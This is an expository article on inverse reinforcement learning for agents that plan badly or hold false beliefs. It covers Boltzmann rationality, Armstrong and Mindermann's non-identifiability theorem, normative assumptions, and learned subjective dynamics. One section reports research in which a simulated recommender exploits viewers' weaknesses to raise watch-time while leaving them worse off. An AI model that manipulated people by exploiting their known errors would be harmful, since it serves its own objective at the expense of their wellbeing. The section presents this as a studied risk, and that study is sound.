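# Inverse reinforcement learning for agents with mistaken beliefs or bounded planning

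## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and where mistakes enter

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer writes a score for outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high score. In the inverse problem, the researcher observes the behaviour and tries to infer the score. For example, economists may watch workers choose between job offers to infer what the workers care about (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). At a larger scale, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that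 improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour requires an assumption about how well the agent pursues that goal. Researchers usually assume it does so almost optimally. Real agents often do worse, and a method that treats their mistakes as preferences infers the wrong goal.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of this work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a position on a map, and picks an action a. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward R(s, a) scores each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less by multiplying a reward that arrives after k steps by γ^k. A policy π(a | s) gives the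 probability of each action in each state.

The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each defines the other, through equations that go back to the mathematician Richard Bellman in the 1950s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

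V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

An optimal agent picks, in every state, an action with the highest Q.

An agent stands at a fork in a path. Prize A is 2 steps away on the left and prize B is 6 steps away on the right. The agent cannot turn back, nothing else on either path is worth anything, and γ is 0.9. At the fork, going left is worth 0.9² × A, or 0.81 A, and going right is worth 0.9⁶ × B, or 0.53 B. If B is worth twice as much as A, an optimal agent goes right, because going right is then worth 1.06 A, which is more than 0.81 A.

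### Running the problem backwards

Now suppose that an observer knows the map and γ but not what the prizes are worth to the agent, and sees it go left and take A. If the agent is optimal, 0.81 A must be at least 0.53 B, so B is worth at most about 1.52 times A (the exact factor is 1/0.9⁴). The observer can infer nothing more. B could be worth 1.5 A, nothing at all, or be something the agent would rather avoid. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since an agent that cares about neither prize could just as well go left.

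In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear control system is optimal for some objective, and the field that grew from this question is still called inverse optimal control. In 1987 the economist John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran a bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin. According to the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1*, Zurcher decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine, and Rust estimated the payoffs that Zurcher was most likely maximising. The computer scientist Stuart Russell presented the problem to machine-learning researchers in 1998 as inverse reinforcement learning. Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Because the set is large, they suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy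 from the alternatives. At the fork, that rule alone pushes the reward for A as high and the reward for B as low as the permitted range allows, so much of the inferred reward comes from the rule rather than from the agent's behaviour.

Some of this ambiguity remains even when the observer knows exactly how the agent plans. When the observer does not, a theorem shows that they cannot separate the agent's goal from its planning using behaviour alone. Ng and Russell avoided the question of how the agent plans by assuming that its behaviour was optimal.

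### Noise as the standard allowance for error

The assumption of strict optimality fits observed behaviour poorly. Suppose the agent comes to the fork ten times, going left nine times and right once. An optimal agent would do this only if the two paths had exactly equal value, so the single right turn implies that B is worth exactly 1.52 times as much as A, or that both are worthless. Any other pair of values gives the record a probability of zero. Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy. It arises because optimal policies are generally deterministic, while people recorded as being in the same state make different choices.

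Researchers in both fields settled on a rule under which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

This is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality or softmax choice. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows without limit the agent becomes optimal.

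An agent that will choose this way in later states too needs values that allow for it. The soft Bellman equation provides them. It keeps the equation for Q and replaces the maximum in the equation for V with a smoothed version:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a))

The soft value is at least the highest Q-value and exceeds it by at most 1/β times the logarithm of the number of actions. If A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and β is 5, the soft value at the fork is 1.11, compared with 1.06 for an optimal agent.

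The nine-to-one record now has a likelihood under every pair of prizes, and the best fit satisfies β × (0.81 A − 0.53 B) = log 9, which is about 2.2. If A is 1 and β is 5, B is 0.70. If β is 10, B is 1.11, and as β grows the estimate rises towards the old bound of 1.52. The inferred goal therefore depends on the agent's competence, which cannot be estimated from this one record. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes the general problem as a duality: if every reward doubles and β halves, the policy stays the same, so only the product of the two can be inferred from choices. Researchers often set β to 1 or another convenient constant. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead fitted β to people's behaviour as they pursued a few rewards that the researchers already knew.

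What the randomness stands for is another matter. In economics the method goes by the name of dynamic discrete choice, and in Rust's version of it the agent makes no mistakes at all. Each time it reaches a state it sees a private bonus or penalty attached to each action, such as mud on the right-hand path that morning, and it picks the action with the highest total. The observer cannot see these shocks. If they follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, with scale σ, the agent's choices look to the observer exactly like the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/σ, and the average value of a state is the soft value above. (Normally distributed shocks give no such tidy formula, which is part of the Gumbel curve's appeal.)

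Machine-learning researchers reached the same equations by a different route. In 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues looked for the most random policy that still collects the same totals of rewarded features as the demonstrator. That policy follows the Boltzmann rule with soft values. Rawat and Rust therefore treat the two traditions as nearly the same model, with different explanations for why choices look random. Economists attribute the randomness to hidden circumstances, while machine-learning researchers attribute it to the agent's taste for randomness, or at least to the modeller's preference for it. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the randomness of their own policies. Choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both give the same probabilities.

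In another early method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007), Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir applied the Boltzmann rule to the ordinary optimal values. This fits neither explanation, because it describes an agent that plans as though it will never slip and then slips. At the fork this makes no difference, because there is only one choice to make. On a longer path with many forks, the two sets of values differ.

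Noise became the default partly because it gives every choice some probability, so a single mistake cannot rule out the true reward, and it needs only one extra parameter. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) presents the random shocks in economists' models as a way to accommodate both variable and suboptimal choices, although the agent in that model always acts optimally. The same form has also been derived in several fields. Pitis lists derivations from choice theory, information theory, econometrics and rational inattention, and adds a new one.

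One step in that argument goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. It assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the gap d between their values, whatever other actions are available, so the ratio can be written as ψ(d). With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third. If the corresponding value gaps are d₁ and d₂, then ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, exp(βd), which give the Boltzmann rule.

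The requirement is strong. Pitis imagines a language model with eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase one another. The rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% only because there are ten of them. Pitis also offers the axioms as a standard for how a designed agent ought to choose, so the derivation is not evidence that the errors of people or animals follow this pattern.

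### Errors that recur in the same direction

Suppose that B is worth twice as much as A to the agent, but it goes left on all ten visits. With A worth 1 and β at 5, the Boltzmann rule gives a left turn a probability of 0.22, and ten in a row a probability of about one in 3.7 million. Lowering β raises these probabilities, but for any β above zero the better action is still more likely, so the probability of a left turn stays below one half and that of ten in a row below one in 1,024. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to take either path, and its behaviour carries no information about the prizes.

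An observer who does not know the rewards will not notice anything odd. The Boltzmann model fits ten left turns well for any value of B below 1.52 times that of A, and the fit improves as the value of B falls. The error therefore ends up in the estimate of the goal, and more data makes the observer more confident in that wrong estimate.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show the same failure in prediction. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days running, although route B is the shortest. A model with the right goal still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day. Boltzmann rationality treats each choice as independent of earlier ones given the present state, so the four days of evidence about the person's habits don't change the prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential rule to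 whole policies. A person draws one policy, with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected return), and keeps to it, so the first few days are evidence of which policy the person drew. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, this predicted human play far better than the ordinary Boltzmann model and about as well as imitation methods that had much more data.

Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution can explain why a person repeats a mistake, but not why mistakes tend in one direction. It gives equal probability to policies with the same expected return, so a mistake that favours near prizes is no more likely than one that favours far prizes and reduces expected return by the same amount. Laidlaw and Dragan also assume that the reward is known and that people are close to optimal.

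Treating mistakes as noise can still be a reasonable rough fix. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases, including a habit of looking only at immediate rewards, which no value of β reproduces. Reward inference still improved when they fitted β to the simulated behaviour instead of setting it to 1. Their analysis suggests that a high β makes the method treat every choice as strong evidence, including the bad ones, while a low β spreads probability over many rewards. At the fork, an observer with a low β infers little from the left turns. That is safer than concluding that B is nearly worthless, but it does not reveal that B is worth twice as much as A.

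To infer the goals of an agent that makes mistakes, the observer needs a model of those mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noise cannot account for all the ways people fall short of optimal choice, and some recent work models some of the others explicitly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann rule for inconsistent choice and adds limited planning and a low weight on distant consequences as separate mechanisms. In their review, Rawat and Rust still find relatively little work on agents that make such mistakes, or on how to tell an agent that cannot optimise from one that optimises on false beliefs.

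A systematic error at the fork could come from wrong beliefs about the world, search that stops too soon, a wrong weighting of time, or information that takes time or effort to get. Any of these could make the agent go left ten times out of ten and pass up a prize it values at 2 A.

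## Why a policy alone does not determine a goal

An observer who saw the agent turn left at the fork a million times instead of ten would know exactly what it does, but would be no closer to knowing which error, if any, lies behind it. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano isolated this problem by granting the observer unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must then find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought that even this easy version remained wide open.

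A machine that predicts an expert perfectly can copy the expert, but to do better it must know which of the expert's choices are mistakes. For example, a perfect predictor of the agent at the fork always outputs "left", which doesn't tell a friend whether to steer the agent right. Christiano therefore called the model of errors "the main affair" in goal inference. Simple error models work in narrow settings where people behave nearly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. Christiano doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

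### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. Their setting is a Markov decision process without its reward, and the candidate rewards take values between −1 and 1. (The range is only a matter of scale, so prizes worth 1 and 2 become prizes worth ½ and 1.)

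A planner p is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it represents all of the agent's competence and errors. Given a reward that makes prize B worth twice as much as prize A, the optimal planner returns "right" at the fork. Given the same reward, a planner that searches only three steps ahead returns "left", because its search never reaches B. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the world and the whole policy, so further observation cannot help.

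For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, namely the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The policy therefore rules out no rewards, and it rules out only those planners that produce π for no reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the proof is trivial, but it shows how much the usual inference depends on the assumed planner. If the planner is optimal, the agent's left turns imply that B is worth at most 1.52 times A. If the planner could be anything, the same turns are consistent with B being worth a hundred times A, or with A being something the agent would rather avoid.

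### Three empty explanations of a left turn

Three of the compatible pairs are so uninformative that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. Each reproduces the agent's behaviour at the fork perfectly.

The indifferent pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always returns the observed policy. Under this pair, the agent turns left even though it has no preference among outcomes. Any other reward would fit the policy equally well, because the planner ignores the reward.

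The greedy pair encodes the whole policy in the reward. Its reward function gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other, so turning left at the fork earns 1 and turning right earns 0. Its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it turns left. Under this pair, the agent likes turning left for its own sake and neither prize matters to it.

The anti-greedy pair reverses both the reward and the planner. Turning left now earns −1 and turning right earns 0, but the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so the agent always turns left even though it dislikes doing so.

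### What ignorance of the planner can cost

Suppose a helper knows an agent's policy, assumes nothing about the agent's planner, and has to choose a path on the agent's behalf. The helper's regret is the value of the best choice under the agent's true reward minus the value of the helper's choice. For any policy the helper follows, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

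*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves the bound for programs that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong in arbitrary ways. Let M and m be the values of the best and worst policies under the reward that puts them furthest apart, and let v be the value of the helper's policy. The helper's regret is then M − v. If the true reward is the negative of this one, the same policy has value −v and the best policy has value −m, so the regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

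Suppose each prize at the fork can be worth anything from −1 to 1. A helper who goes left when A is worth −1 and B is worth 1 gets −0.81 instead of 0.53. That regret of 1.34 is the largest possible, and the bound is half of this, 0.67. Tossing a coin has a worst-case expected regret of exactly 0.67, so without any assumption about the planner, the helper has no better guarantee however long it watches the agent. The bound concerns only the worst case, however, and a helper with sensible expectations about what agents tend to want could do much better on average.

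In the published NIPS 2018 reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, one reviewer saw little new in their version of this bound and advised them to emphasize their results about simplicity more.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists usually get around results like this with Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits. In an earlier essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong recalls expecting this to work. The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

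The argument against the razor starts from the fact that no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy itself. A short program can compute the policy from any such pair by applying the planner to the reward, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.

The degenerate pairs are close to this lower bound on complexity. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy produces each of them. The greedy pair, for example, needs a test of whether an action matches the policy and a loop that finds the highest-scoring action. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

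Any planner-reward pair (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R), where −p treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Both pairs give the same policy. Their complexities are nearly equal, because negating the planner and the reward turns either pair into the other. If the agent at the fork values prize A at 1 and prize B at 2 but searches only three steps ahead, the agent in the mirror pair values them at −1 and −2 and plans so badly that it walks into A. A helper who believed the mirror pair would remove both prizes.

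Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about degenerate and mirror pairs, assuming that the programming language can express these few operations briefly. Complexity depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the intended pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is enormously long. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and which languages count as reasonable is an open problem. The NIPS reviewer complained that an earlier draft did not bound the constant in its results. The number of pairs within a given distance of the minimum complexity grows exponentially with that distance, so "among the simplest" means little if the constant is large. The final paper still leaves the size of the constant to intuition. This is a minor worry for the mirror pair, because a minus sign is short to write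 in any language people use.

The remaining claim is that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements about which choices are mistakes, is well above the floor. This is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every error. At the fork, the policy specifies only that the agent goes left, while a reasonable pair also specifies that the agent loses 0.25 A by doing so. For a person, the pair would have to specify such amounts in every situation, and account for why irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier opinions, so splitting behaviour into planner and reward involves choices that the behaviour does not settle. Centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple rule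 for making the split.

These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. Human behaviour is also very complex. If the brain does contain something like goals and a planning process, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might encode the reasonable pair and derive the behaviour from it. The degenerate pairs, which have to include a program for the behaviour, would then be slightly longer.

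The proved results are still enough to make Occam's razor unreliable. Data can ordinarily correct a mistaken first guess, but compatible pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so data never changes the odds between them. If a pair and its mirror image differ in complexity by at most 10 bits, a rule that halves the probability for every extra bit gives odds of at most about 1,000 to 1, and these may favour the wrong pair.

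### Attempts to get round the result

When the observer knows the planner, watching the agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant, as Rawat and Rust report. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) considers an unknown planner that is fairly simple and stays the same across similar environments. Observing several environments then rules out some explanations of the agent's behaviour. For example, if the prizes swap places and the agent now goes right, its planner cannot be one that always returns "left". But an agent that maximises R on every map behaves exactly like one that minimises −R on every map, so observing more maps cannot distinguish them. To rule out the minimising agent, Shah and colleagues had to assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that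 the observer knows its reward in some of the tasks. Their experiments with these assumptions gave mixed results.

A penalty on computation time does not rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. It does count against a naive version of the greedy pair, which runs the whole policy once for every available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy pair can avoid this penalty if planners may read the program that computes the reward. The planner then recognises a reward of the form "1 for doing what the policy does" and runs the policy once. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This rules out all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others. These results do not cover every possible penalty. In a note introducing a repost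 of Armstrong's essay, Shah called the argument suggestive for other ways of favouring simple models, since the proof applies specifically to Kolmogorov complexity.

Evidence from inside an agent may help identify its goal when its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and she calls when Bob bets with great confidence. She may want his money and believe her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, her code might distinguish them. One version would estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call if they were above half, while the other would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call if they were below half. This works only if the labels in the code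 mean what they appear to mean. With a human brain, someone would first have to work out which activity represents cards, confidence or winning.

### Normative assumptions

Despite these results, people judge one another's goals all the time and often reach the same conclusions. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions: regret* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between planner-reward pairs with the same policy. Because no observation can confirm or refute such an assumption, Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward.

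The post's main example is a person who receives either a sword or a phone at random, and says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone. These statements are themselves behaviour, and they also fit someone who merely likes saying those words on those occasions. If we assume that expressions of regret reveal what people want, then the person prefers the sword. Even then, an anti-rational explanation remains, in which the person wants the sword, means to lie about it, and accidentally tells the truth. If the person also tried to get the sword, over many repetitions, that explanation would look contrived. But people also feign delight at presents from relatives, and a rule for when to trust what they say is complicated. An agent at the fork that said "I should have gone right" after each left turn would raise the same questions.

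In the comments on Armstrong's earlier essay, he and a reader disagreed about how many assumptions are needed, though neither proved their claim. The reader argued that a few obvious tests would be enough. For example, someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich presumably did not want to stab themselves. Armstrong agreed that such tests rule out the degenerate pairs, but he expected many other wrong rewards to remain. He thought that adding enough tests would amount to writing the right reward by hand.

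Weak assumptions about how an agent behaves can leave much about its preferences undetermined. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. Under this assumption, an observer can infer the agent's preferred action in each state but generally not how it ranks the others. Assuming Boltzmann rationality allows a much fuller estimate, with errors that depend on how often the agent visits each state.

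### The risk in learning only part of the answer

An AI system that acquires its normative assumptions by trial and error will have only a partial picture of people for some time. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this stage is dangerous, because whatever the system learns about people's values or errors also helps it predict and manipulate their behaviour. They consider knowledge of errors the most dangerous kind, because a system that knows only people's weaknesses can exploit them and give nothing in return. If it knew only what they wanted, it would have to offer them something they want. For example, a seller who learned that the agent at the fork favours near prizes, but not what it values, could profit by putting something worthless two steps away.

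They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender designed to get people to watch videos to the end. Each video has five features related to the viewer's preferences and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. Viewers benefit only from the first five. A system given information about both a viewer's preferences and weaknesses got videos watched about 77% of the time, but left viewers worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the video the viewer would like best got videos watched about 46% of the time and left viewers better off. Among systems that started with only one kind of information, the one given preferences did the least harm, though the harm grew as it learned the viewers' weaknesses.

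Much of this result is built into the model, since the tricks never benefit the viewer and the harmful systems all pursue watching for its own sake. But the model does show that a system can use an accurate account of someone's errors to exploit those errors as well as to correct for them. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning values directly is safer than learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour.

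## Agents with false beliefs about the world

Suppose that prize B is always waiting at the end of the right-hand path, but the agent believes there is only a 0.3 chance that it's available. To the agent, going right is then worth 0.3 × 0.53 B, or 0.16 B, while going left is still worth 0.81 A. It goes left if it values B at less than 5.08 times A. If it values B at 2 A, it goes left on every visit as long as it puts the chance that B is available below 0.76.

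If p is the chance the agent gives B, the bound of 1.52 A applies to p × B, not to B itself. B could be worth 3.05 A at p = 0.5 and 15 A at p = 0.1. Doubt about a prize and indifference to it affect the choice in the same way, so the observer must know one to infer the other.

Two mistakes could explain the 0.3. The agent may be wrong about how the world responds to its actions, and so plan with subjective dynamics T̂ that differ from the true dynamics T. For example, it may know that B is there but think that the right-hand path is icy and that it would slide off seven times in ten. Or it may understand the paths but be wrong about the present situation, because it thinks somebody has probably taken B already. The mistake is then in its belief state, the probabilities it gives to the situations it might be in.

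Both mistakes explain a single choice at the fork equally well, but they lead to different behavior in other situations. Glimpsing B through the trees would correct the agent's mistake about B but not its mistaken fear of ice. That fear would also deter the agent from pursuing any other prize at the end of the right-hand path.

In both cases the planning is sound. The observer assumes a Boltzmann or optimal planner and leaves open only what the agent believes. This assumption rules out a planner that ignores its reward or works against it, but it does not remove the trade-off between p and B.

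### Planning with the wrong dynamics

An agent with subjective dynamics solves the soft Bellman equation with its believed transition function T̂ in place of the true one, T, and then follows the Boltzmann rule. Its choices depend on T̂, but the state it reaches after each choice depends on T, so a driver who underestimates how slippery the ice is can still skid.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, turned this into an inference problem with three unknowns: the reward, the subjective dynamics and the true dynamics. The log-probability of a recorded journey is a sum over its steps:

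Σ_t [ log π(a_t | s_t; R, T̂) + log T(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t) ]

The first term is the probability that the agent picks the action it did, and the second is the probability that the world responds as it did. For each guess at the unknowns, the algorithm computes the soft Q-values, works out how they would change with a small change in each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to make the record more probable. Working out these changes takes repeated calculation, which Herman and colleagues prove converges to a single answer because each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

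The formula allows T̂ to differ from T, but the experiments assume that the expert knows the true dynamics, which the algorithm tries to learn from few demonstrations. A simulated traveller crosses a map made from satellite images. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 in open country and 0.3 in forest, so the long way round is often better than a short cut. The traveller's detours are therefore evidence that the forest is hard to cross, even in places the traveller never enters. Using this evidence, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than two standard methods that estimated the dynamics from observed movements alone. Its estimates also carried over better to a second map.

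This result applies to well-informed travellers. If T̂ may differ from T, the earlier trade-off between rewards and beliefs returns, since a traveller who avoids the forest may dislike trees rather than hold a false belief about the forest.

### Learning the belief before the goal

One way to break the trade-off is to first watch the agent on tasks where its goal is known. Suppose the agent goes left when a prize known to be worth 4 A replaces B, and right when the prize is worth 6 A. Then p must lie between 0.25 and 0.38, and the observer can use that range when a prize of unknown worth appears in the same place.

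Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed an algorithm on this principle, called inverse soft Q-learning, for problems too large for such arithmetic. A person performs several training tasks, and task i has a known reward R_i. The algorithm keeps a separate soft Q-function for each task, because each has its own goal, and a single T̂ for all of them, because the person's beliefs stay the same. It then looks for the Q-functions and the T̂ that make the person's actions most probable under the Boltzmann rule, subject to one constraint. The soft Bellman error

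δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ_s′ T̂(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

must be zero for every state and action. Without this constraint, the Q-functions could take any values that reproduce the actions and would carry no information about beliefs. With it, the algorithm can make an action look attractive only by changing what T̂ predicts will follow.

In practice the algorithm enforces the constraint only approximately, by adding the squared errors, times a constant, to the quantity it minimises. When the states are continuous, such as positions and speeds, it computes the errors only at states sampled from random play, and T̂ predicts one next state instead of a distribution.

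Many versions of T̂, the person's internal model of the dynamics, can fit the same actions. With a single training task, a T̂ that predicts the best possible next state for every action can explain the person's behavior. Training on tasks with different targets rules this out, because no single prediction suits them all. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T̂ to next states that some real action could reach, which assumes the person mistakes the effect of one action for that of another.

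An observer can put the learned T̂ into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward of a new task. A program can also use T̂ to help the person without knowing the reward. It infers from T̂ which next state the person expects their input to produce, then takes the action that comes closest to producing that state in the real world.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated people whose mistakes the researchers had chosen. In one simulation, the person confused the four direction buttons while moving on a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. The estimate of T̂ improved with the number of training tasks. A confusion that was the same everywhere was much easier to learn than one that varied from square to square. In another simulation, the person steered a point as if the arrow keys set its speed, but the keys set its acceleration, so the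 person kept overshooting. The algorithm correctly inferred that this person believed the point had no inertia.

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether the learned beliefs help to recover a goal. When the buttons were mixed up in the same way everywhere, the standard method, which assumes that the person knows the true dynamics, failed to learn the reward, but it learned an accurate reward once it used the learned T̂. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimates the reward and the beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach. Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They say that their own algorithm can in principle also run with unknown rewards, but that the right T̂ is then usually too hard to find.

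Finally, twelve people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. Each of nine landing sites served as a separate task. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the best-fitting T̂ was a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with a program that used this T̂ to translate their inputs. With help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). They made 84 actions a minute instead of 18. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

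The main evidence that T̂ was right is that the help worked, which is indirect because nobody knows what the players really believed. The help also slowed the craft by 30% on average, which would benefit a player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people who know the true dynamics may plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much computation. Their models of T̂ for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and they note that larger models would need better ways of choosing among the versions that fit.

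### Ratings from people who misjudge a robot

False beliefs also distort the judgements people make about others. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that stays out of the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who thinks it can clean any floor gives it a low rating. A program that assumes the owner knows the robot's limits will misread that rating as a preference.

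Gong and Zhang assume that a person rating a robot first imagines the best policy for it, given the person's reward and their beliefs, T̂, about what the robot can do. The rating is then the highest possible score times the geometric mean of the probabilities that this policy gives to the robot's actions. The algorithm starts with separate prior distributions over the reward and T̂, and adjusts both to fit the ratings.

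In one simulation, the rater wanted the robot to reach one corner of a grid and avoid another, but thought that its "up" and "down" actions were swapped. Two methods that assumed the rater was well informed learned nearly the opposite of the true preferences, as expected, because a rater who wants the robot to go up will praise it for choosing "down". The distance between the learned and true rewards was 23.3 and 26.7 for these methods, 16.4 for a version of Herman and colleagues' method that Gong and Zhang had adapted to ratings, and 12.2 for Gong and Zhang's own method.

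The researchers also ran an online study in which participants watched a robot fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a robot on wheels, and 12 people in each group gave valid answers. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but the group that saw it expected more spilling than the other group did (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale) and cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From the ratings alone, the algorithm recovered the direction of both differences. A version that fixed T̂ at the true dynamics got the difference in preferences backwards.

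This checks the direction of two differences between small groups against answers to two survey questions. Shaheen (2026) reports related evidence that human feedback can reflect people's beliefs about the dynamics as well as what they want, and that standard methods can wrongly treat a misconception as a preference.

Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply to their problem, because it depends on the planner being unknown. They concede that many combinations of reward and belief still fit the same ratings and that the choice among them depends on assumptions such as the prior. Similarly, an observer at the fork who knew only about the left turns could get separate estimates of p and B only from the prior.

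### Assuming that the agent is mostly right

A prior can also express how accurate the observer thinks the agent's beliefs are. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who has recordings of an expert and cannot try anything out in the real environment. They choose R and T̂ to maximise the average, over the recorded steps, of

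log π(a | s; R, T̂) + λ log T̂(s′ | s, a)

The second term rewards a T̂ that predicts what really happened next. A large λ means the observer expects the expert's model of the world to be accurate, while λ near zero leaves T̂ almost unrestricted, roughly as in Herman and colleagues' method.

The restriction matters because the expert's actions can look sensible either if the reward is high where the expert went or if T̂ predicts very good outcomes for those actions. Wei and colleagues show this with an expert who crosses a grid of 25 squares towards one corner. With λ at 0.001, the inferred dynamics allowed impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal, and the estimated weight on the true goal square was only 0.21 instead of the correct 1. With λ at 0.5 or 10, that weight roughly doubled and the impossible moves became rarer.

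A large λ also makes the learned policy robust, which Wei and colleagues regard as their main finding. With β at 1, the log-probability of an action under the Boltzmann rule is Q − V, where Q is the reward at that step plus the discounted value expected at the next. When these log-probabilities are summed along a recorded path, with later steps discounted, each expected value cancels with the next step's V if T̂ predicts the next state well. The sum is then the total discounted reward along the expert's path minus V at the starting point.

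V at the start state measures how well an agent could do if T̂ were correct, and the fit improves as V falls. Along the expert's route, the λ term keeps T̂ close to the recorded data, so T̂ cannot become much more pessimistic there. Off the route there are no data, and fitting pushes T̂ towards the worst outcomes. A policy that plans with T̂ therefore stays close to what the expert did and does not pursue rewards that exist only because of errors in the model.

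Wei and colleagues tested two versions of the method on three simulated robots, with three sets of recorded movements per robot. Their method did better than earlier methods for learning from recordings in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more.

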